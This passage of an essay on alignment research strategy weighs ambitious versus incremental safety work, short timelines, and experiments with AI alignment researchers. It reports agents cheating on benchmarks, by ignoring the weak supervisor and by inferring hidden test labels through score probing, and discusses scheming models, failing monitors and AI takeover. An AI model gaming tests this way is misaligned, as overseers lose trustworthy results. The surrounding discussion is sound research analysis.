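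X builds this advice into its funding. X's *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual* describes a first stage in which investigators get a few weeks and a few thousand dollars to understand an idea's biggest risks. This stage eliminates dozens of ideas. In the next stage, a couple of people spend a few months building prototypes of the hardest parts. One later project, Foghorn, turned seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Making the fuel was relatively straightforward, so the team focused on whether the fuel could compete on price within five years, and eventually closed its own project.

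The advice suits work in which the easy parts have no other use. X describes them as simple tasks that people know they can do later. But proven file controls protect payroll records even if nobody builds an honest model, and adding them later may be too late if a company has already deployed a dangerous one. A team can recognise a pedestal by asking whether anyone would want the piece if the hard part failed. Half the lemmas of an unfinished safety proof are a pedestal because nobody would want them, whereas other researchers could still use a good test set.

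Foghorn also had a price to beat, but nobody has a comparable measure of a reporter's honesty about facts that no person can check. An alignment team that starts with its central problem may therefore work for years without getting a clear answer. If an attempt at that problem takes ten years and has a 95% chance of failing, the chance of failure averages less than 1% per month, so it wouldn't come first under Steinhardt's rule. The rule favours quick tests that could eliminate an approach to the central problem. For example, in the builder-breaker game that Christiano's team plays, one plausible counterexample can eliminate a training method before anyone spends money on it.

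Failing such a test doesn't always mean the idea is wrong. Steinhardt points out that an experiment may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, and recommends finding out why it failed before drawing a conclusion. Otherwise, a team that starts with the hardest part may abandon a good approach because of a bad first attempt.

### Has the field stopped trying to solve alignment?

The order of tasks within a project matters little if nobody in the field is working on the hard part. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, made roughly this complaint in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its move to measurable tasks on current models.

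Ngo first objected to how the team chooses its work. The team wants results within about ten years and selects problems by their likely impact and its own strengths. Ngo thinks this steers people away from important science, because it is nearly impossible to predict how a major discovery will be useful. Newton, for example, could hardly have foreseen how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it.

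Ngo was harsher about other parts of the field, including evaluations, forecasts, safety cases, alarming demonstrations and proposals for laws. Ngo wrote that much of this work is "not even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment" and seems to be aimed mainly at persuading politicians. Ngo considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than these, but feared it was a step in the same direction.

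Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental. Shah added that many people sincerely believe incremental work can substantially reduce the risk and haven't simply given up. Shah's examples included AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, and monitoring models' written reasoning. Shah thought such methods could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know beforehand that they would. Another commenter didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental work could still greatly reduce risk.

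In response, Ngo separated two complaints. The first, which covered most of the original examples, was about work that isn't meant to make models more aligned. The second was that even people who do try to align models mostly use engineering, and Ngo would like them to do more science. By science, Ngo means work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether a solution will work.

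Ngo doesn't claim that everyone will die without this science. Engineering might reduce the risk, but Ngo would regard that as lucky, because engineering can also do harm. For example, Ngo can't tell whether training models on human feedback is good overall, because it makes models better behaved but also helped turn them into popular products. To Ngo, only interpretability and agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed systems) seem reliably beneficial.

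Shah accepts that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but thinks the field as a whole substantially reduces the risk in expectation. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by two percentage points and a 10% chance of raising it by three, for an expected reduction of 1.5 points. Shah would count that as good work, but someone who wants to be confident of doing no harm might still avoid it.

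Shah also found Ngo's position hard to reconcile with Ngo's estimate that the chance of disaster is below 50%. On an S-shaped success curve, such odds usually fall on the steep part, where ordinary improvements should make a noticeable difference. Ngo's position could still fit the estimate if survival is either almost certain or almost impossible and we don't know which, or if people can't tell improvements from mistakes, but Shah thought few people hold such views. The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks engineering is useless, but it doesn't show that the field has enough science, since better science would also help on the steep part of the curve.

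Both sides also appeal to history. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo notes that people have often dramatically underestimated how much scientific knowledge would grow and what problems it could solve. Shah's observation about incremental progress is just as true, but we can't tell from either pattern which kind of problem alignment is.

*The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble* makes a stronger version of Ngo's charge. It argues that people need to work out what an aligned superintelligence would be like before anyone builds a misaligned one, and that researchers have made very little progress on this. Nanda is similarly pessimistic in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He doubts that anyone can be highly confident about how a complex system will behave in unpredictable situations, but concludes that researchers should improve the odds as much as they can.

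Ngo's demand is too strict to apply to every project. Proven file controls make some accidents impossible, even though they don't bring anyone closer to an aligned model. But the demand is fair when applied to the field as a whole, because if every team chose projects like file controls, nobody would be working on the models' goals.

### Looking under the streetlight

Researchers can also neglect the central problem without meaning to. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2024 that people in the field choose problems they can make progress on over those that must be solved for humanity to survive, like a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Tractable work produces papers, which attract funding and students, and newcomers learn what alignment research is supposed to be from the most visible examples.

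The argument explains why a field might drift, but not how far this one has drifted. One reader of the DeepMind post defended looking under the lamp first, because if the keys are there, you would find them fastest that way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the lamp, where a search takes five minutes, and an 80% chance that they are in the dark, where it takes an hour. Starting under the lamp takes 53 minutes on average, and starting in the dark takes 61. Searching under the lamp a second time would be a mistake, because by then the keys can only be in the dark.

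A time limit can make researchers move on from a project. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period and then try to show that what they learned helps with an objective task. The DeepMind team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and expects the best length to vary. It also suggests discussing the result with someone outside the project and extending the limit no more than once. The team has reason to be cautious, because after its first six months of work on sparse autoencoders, it had learned little about whether they could do what it hoped.

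One objection is that the greatest discoveries may come from long, undirected exploration. The team admits this might be true, and its members disagree about how much of this work the field needs. But they think curiosity-driven research is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it. They also treat the time limit as a point to decide whether to continue, and say people can attack the same hard problem repeatedly with different approaches. Research with slower feedback, such as designing new network architectures, needs longer limits.

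This is more compatible with Wentworth's view than it seems. A field can have too much curiosity-driven research and still neglect its central problem if researchers find other questions more interesting.

However, the DeepMind team's favourite success doesn't fit its own method very well. The Anthropic group that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested usually explores a behaviour freely until it understands it. The group's leader, Jack Lindsey, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before then. The DeepMind team considers the group unusually successful at exploring this way, and doubts that many others could relax the limits on exploration as safely.

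Strict time limits are also riskier for a field than for one researcher. In 50 weeks, a researcher with a two-week limit per idea can try 25 ideas. If each has a 4% chance of showing promise in that time, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But the researcher will always drop an idea that takes 30 weeks to show promise, and if every team uses the same limit, nobody will discover that promise. Funders can reduce this risk by giving some teams much longer, preferably teams that can explain why work on their problem shows no early signs of promise.

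### When milestones replace the goal

A project may keep its original name and mission statement long after its daily work has changed. Several signs can reveal this:

- **The hard part keeps starting later.** In the four-stage plan for latent knowledge, the team might adapt its detector to a fifth and sixth kind of work while the practice version of the hard problem remains unbuilt.
- **Success changes nobody's expectations.** If the team reaches a milestone and still thinks the full goal is exactly as likely as before, the milestone probably wasn't a step towards it.
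- **The team keeps a measure that it knows is misleading.** An example is a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts about lying, which researchers go on improving because the score still rises.
- **Understanding no longer counts as a result.** *The pragmatic interpretability trap* suggests asking separately whether a method improved a safety measure and whether it taught anyone how the model works.

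A team may have good reasons to change its goal, as ARIA did when it turned to cybersecurity. The danger is that funders and other researchers will still believe someone is working on the original problem.

### When ambition becomes an excuse

A project with a 10% chance of success will usually have little to show, so a long period without results doesn't show that an ambitious team is avoiding tests. It is more worrying if the researchers can't describe any result that would change their plans, because outsiders then can't tell whether the team is being patient or stubborn. By contrast, Christiano has said how soon ARC might discover that it is failing, and Foghorn's team knew that an uncompetitive price would end its project.

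The team's explanations of its failures are also evidence of whether it understands its approach. A team can use Steinhardt's warning that one experiment covers only a tiny part of an idea to excuse any number of failed experiments. But a team that understands why an attempt failed should be able to predict which change will fix it, and then test that prediction. If each new attempt fails for a different reason that nobody predicted, the team probably doesn't understand its approach.

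Some teams reject every available test as too easy or too unlike the real problem. They may be right, since today's models could lack the property that matters. One commenter on the DeepMind post reasonably proposed that researchers may do without a measurable task if they can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is still worth continuing. The commenter called this a much higher bar, because such arguments are hard for other researchers to check.

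A funder can ask an ambitious team to name the quickest test that its main idea might fail, and to say when the team will run it. For a theoretical agenda, the test might be a week of looking for counterexamples. If the team keeps postponing even that, its lack of results may not be due to an unusually hard problem.

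## Do short timelines and AI researchers change the choice?

Even an ambitious team that has identified its quickest tests may not have time to act on the results. If powerful AI is three years away, a safeguard that works next year looks like a better use of money than a theory that needs thirty years. But AI systems can also do research, so they may be able to continue an unfinished theory much faster than the people who started it. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can tell when the AI's work is correct.

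### The case for results people can use now

A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years of the comment, and a 50% chance within five. If results that arrive after this automation are useless, a project that takes two and a half years keeps about three quarters of its expected value, one that takes five years keeps half, and one that takes decades keeps almost none.

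The commenter would plan for short timelines even if they weren't the most likely, because fewer people are preparing for them, the near future is easier to plan for, and AI that arrives soon is more dangerous. Forethought doesn't think short timelines clearly have the advantage. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) multiplies the probability of a timeline by "leverage", the expected impact of a strategy if that timeline turns out to be right. If short timelines have a 25% chance, work aimed at them must do three times as much good there as other work would do in the remaining 75% to have the same expected impact.

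### Leaving a theory for AI to finish

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that unfinished work can be useful even if timelines are certain to be short. Once AI systems can do alignment research, someone will have to tell them what to work on, and people can give clearer directions about ideas they already partly understand. A theory that would take people decades to finish could therefore be useful after three years, as part of the instructions to an AI. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

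Nesov mainly has agent foundations and decision theory in mind, since interpretability and AI control can be useful sooner. On this view, even a clear problem statement is a partial success. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) left its problem unsolved, but human and AI readers can learn from its example of a diamond in a vault what a solution must do and why many attempts fail.

Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, agrees that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but guesses that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. A theory otherwise worth 5 would then be worth 0.5, less than a modest detector worth 1. Charbel-Raphaël also warns that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in the AI's research, and that theorists have a motive to find Nesov's argument convincing. Even if the factor of ten is wrong, Charbel-Raphaël is right to compare the theory with whatever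 else the theorists could have done.

Someone also has to set the AI to work on the theory. Nikola Jurkovic expects the leaders of AI companies to decide what their AI researchers study, so he thinks theorists need to win those leaders' respect beforehand. John Wentworth replies that outsiders can use publicly available models to work on their own research agendas, as they already do. Lucas Teixeira and Thane Ruthenis are less confident, because companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research or stop selling models that become too dangerous. If so, a theory that no company takes seriously may go unused.

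### Research that people can't grade

A company can automate a task much more easily if it can tell whether the AI did it well, because it can train the AI on that judgement and keep making corrections. In a later essay of his series on alignment, Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

- **"Number go up" research** has a clear score, such as how often a model cheats on a set of tasks.
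- **Normal science** also requires people to interpret results, but they can check an interpretation with further experiments or mathematics.
- **Conceptual research**, such as identifying new threats or judging an overall safety strategy, has neither check. People can only think about it and argue.

People have a fairly good record of judging normal science, but they keep disagreeing about philosophy and predictions of the distant future. An AI trained on their opinions of conceptual work might learn to flatter them, or produce work they don't know how to assess.

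This complicates Nesov's argument, because agent foundations is largely conceptual. The research that most needs AI to finish it in time is also where people would find it hardest to tell whether the AI had succeeded.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first. AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods such as debate and interpretability, and people could use the best of these methods to judge conceptual work. The first target would be an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build one without major untestable conceptual advances. He also concedes that conceptual research may be no harder to automate in practice than empirical research, since AI is already decent at philosophy.

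In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried about empirical research done by AI, even when the AI isn't scheming. Even experiments that look easy to grade depend on judgements, such as whether a test of honesty really measures honesty. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers don't notice, and copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

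Suppose an AI writes ten papers about whether a new model is scheming, and each reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, the probability is still 33%. In most sciences, later work would expose the mistake, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous model first. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods such as debate don't handle this kind of correlation well.

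### Experiments with AI alignment researchers

AI researchers have so far succeeded most clearly on problems with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors. A weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and the copies have to get the best performance out of the stronger model without seeing the correct labels. A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap between the weak model's performance and the stronger model's performance after training on correct labels.

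Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The AI agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' methods worked less well elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second-best worsened results in coding. One of the leading methods produced no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic also acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

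The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One ignored the weak model and chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, which was usually right. Agents also worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they found, but patching old hacks couldn't prevent new ones.

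In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten alignment failures, including deception and reward hacking. They designed methods for training a small model and tested them on three to five benchmarks per failure. The researchers scored each method by the geometric mean of how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed on each benchmark, so the agents couldn't win by doing well on only one. Closing 90% of one gap and none of another, for example, would score zero. For every failure, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

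For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, but couldn't test and revise it. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures that the humans covered, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair contest, partly because the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, thirty agent runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't.

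In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests the approach isn't limited to small models, although the score covers only the ten failures.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that humans still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, but their agents were given benchmarks, whereas the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to create them. Both results make sense if people add a lot until someone has decided what to measure, and little after that. *Aligning Autoresearch* also reports that current agents aren't good enough at locating hacks, so people can't yet rely on them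 to find a benchmark's flaws.

### How to hand over unfinished work

An AI can make better use of an unfinished agenda if the agenda defines success precisely. ARC's matching sampling principle does this by replacing the vague aim of explaining a network with limits on error and computing time. Sub-goals that people can check also help, because they show early whether the AI is making progress. For example, ARC could ask for an estimate that beats sampling on a small trained network before asking for one on a language model.

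Human researchers usually publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that didn't. Wen and colleagues point out that AI researchers can record every dead end so that others don't repeat it. When Chen and colleagues stopped agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing a shared review of earlier research lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results only suggest that sharing information helps.

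Too much detail can make it worse to hand a project over to AI researchers. Wen's agents did best when each had a different but vague direction, such as trying interpretability tools. They did worse when the researchers prescribed a workflow or gave them specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. A team would probably do better to hand over the problem, the tests and the record of failures, and let the AI choose its methods.

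None of these experiments tested whether an AI can continue a half-built theory. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and meeting records from a completed research project and comparing how well the agents and human researchers continue it. If they did badly, theorists would have less reason to expect AI to finish their work. One of Nesov's commenters concluded that the most important things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and early evidence of whether it will work.

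### The Riemann hypothesis and the price of a proof

Mathematics shows how the effort research takes changes when AI is very good at work that a computer can check. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is that every number *s* for which the zeta function ζ(*s*) equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician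 outside Anthropic, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

As with the software proofs, nobody has to read either version to trust the result, but people have to check that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should. If the definition of ζ were wrong, a flawless proof would be about some other function. Mathematicians had done much of this work in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Lean's mathematical library.

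Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a model not to be scheming. Suppose researchers need six months to state a safety theorem properly and two years to prove it. If AI cuts the proof to one month, the total falls from 30 months to seven. Six of those months are spent stating the theorem, so even an instant proof would save only one more month.

AI can make it easier to choose which statement to prove. A team can propose a definition, ask an AI to prove what follows from it, and drop the definition if the consequences are absurd, but people still have to recognise when they are. This was mostly not a problem in the proofs for 123 software libraries, because their statements came from existing tests. ARIA's decision to stop funding its own machine-learning work makes more sense for proof search than for writing specifications.

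### Christiano's case for preparing a backup

In his 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano argues against concentrating on today's safeguards and leaving new approaches until later, even if AI will soon do a lot of the research. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

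Christiano worries that similar methods would fail together. Researchers now try to adjust training so that models generalise well, but sufficiently capable models might always learn to do whatever training rewards. Monitoring would stop working once people couldn't recognise a malicious action even after someone had pointed it out. Better tests might still reveal that a model was misaligned, but people might not be able to fix it.

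They could try to delay more powerful AI, but Christiano expects this would gain them months or years rather than decades. Immediate threats would take up much of their attention during that time. AI systems might still produce conceptual work that looks better than it is, and people might not understand solutions in an unfamiliar field quickly enough to rely on them. A theory that researchers had already worked out would save some of their limited attention.

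Christiano also sees little point in waiting to learn how existing methods fail. His 2016 description of advanced AI still fits the systems of 2026, and AI may change less between now and when it becomes broadly superhuman than it has in the past ten years.

Christiano also gives one of the strongest objections. Existing methods may be good enough in principle, but AI could take over because developers apply them badly. Suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and that AI takes over in 60% of those cases and 15% of the others. Breakdown accounts for 15 percentage points of risk and poor implementation for about 11. A backup that prevented a tenth of the takeovers after a breakdown would remove 1.5 points. Work on implementation would do more good if it prevented more than about 13% of the other takeovers. These figures are invented, but they show that someone could accept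 Christiano's estimate and still reasonably choose to improve existing methods.

A commenter doubted that the existing methods deserve so much credit, arguing that developers mostly train models in environments vaguely associated with good behaviour and that this hasn't aligned even current models. Christiano replied that current models won't take over and that developers could push the methods much harder. If the commenter is right, 20–30% is too low and the need for a new approach is greater, though ARC's may not be the right one.

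Christiano's argument is strongest for conceptual work, where more AI labour may not make up for scarce human judgement. It is weaker for problems that already have a good way to score results, because AI researchers can try hundreds of methods in the time a delay would provide.

### Which partial results gain value?

| Partial result | Value when AI labour is plentiful | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A test that is hard to cheat on | Rises most | Agents can try hundreds of methods against it, but will also exploit its flaws |
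| A precise problem statement | Rises | An AI can start work at once, and people can recognise a solution |
| A record of failed attempts | Rises | Agents can avoid repeating them |
| A proof checker | Rises | There are more proofs to check |
| A working safeguard | Holds until AI can build a better one | It protects people in the meantime, including from AI researchers |
| A half-built theory with no way to test it | Uncertain | An AI can extend it, but people may not be able to tell whether the extension is right |
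| A lemma, or a training method for a failure with good benchmarks | Falls | An AI can probably find another one quickly |
| Software that takes years to write | Falls | An AI may soon write it much more cheaply |

Jurkovic concludes that researchers should delay projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering is cheap. One exception is software that people need before then.

In the four-stage plan for latent knowledge, AI labour would make the practice version of the hard problem much more useful. Agents could try hundreds of reporters on the small model and its hidden documents. The team would need to hold back some documents for a final test, because the agents might find a way to score well without producing an honest reporter. The team should still build the detector of false reports early if the company already uses agents whose reports it can't trust, since those agents may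 also do the research.
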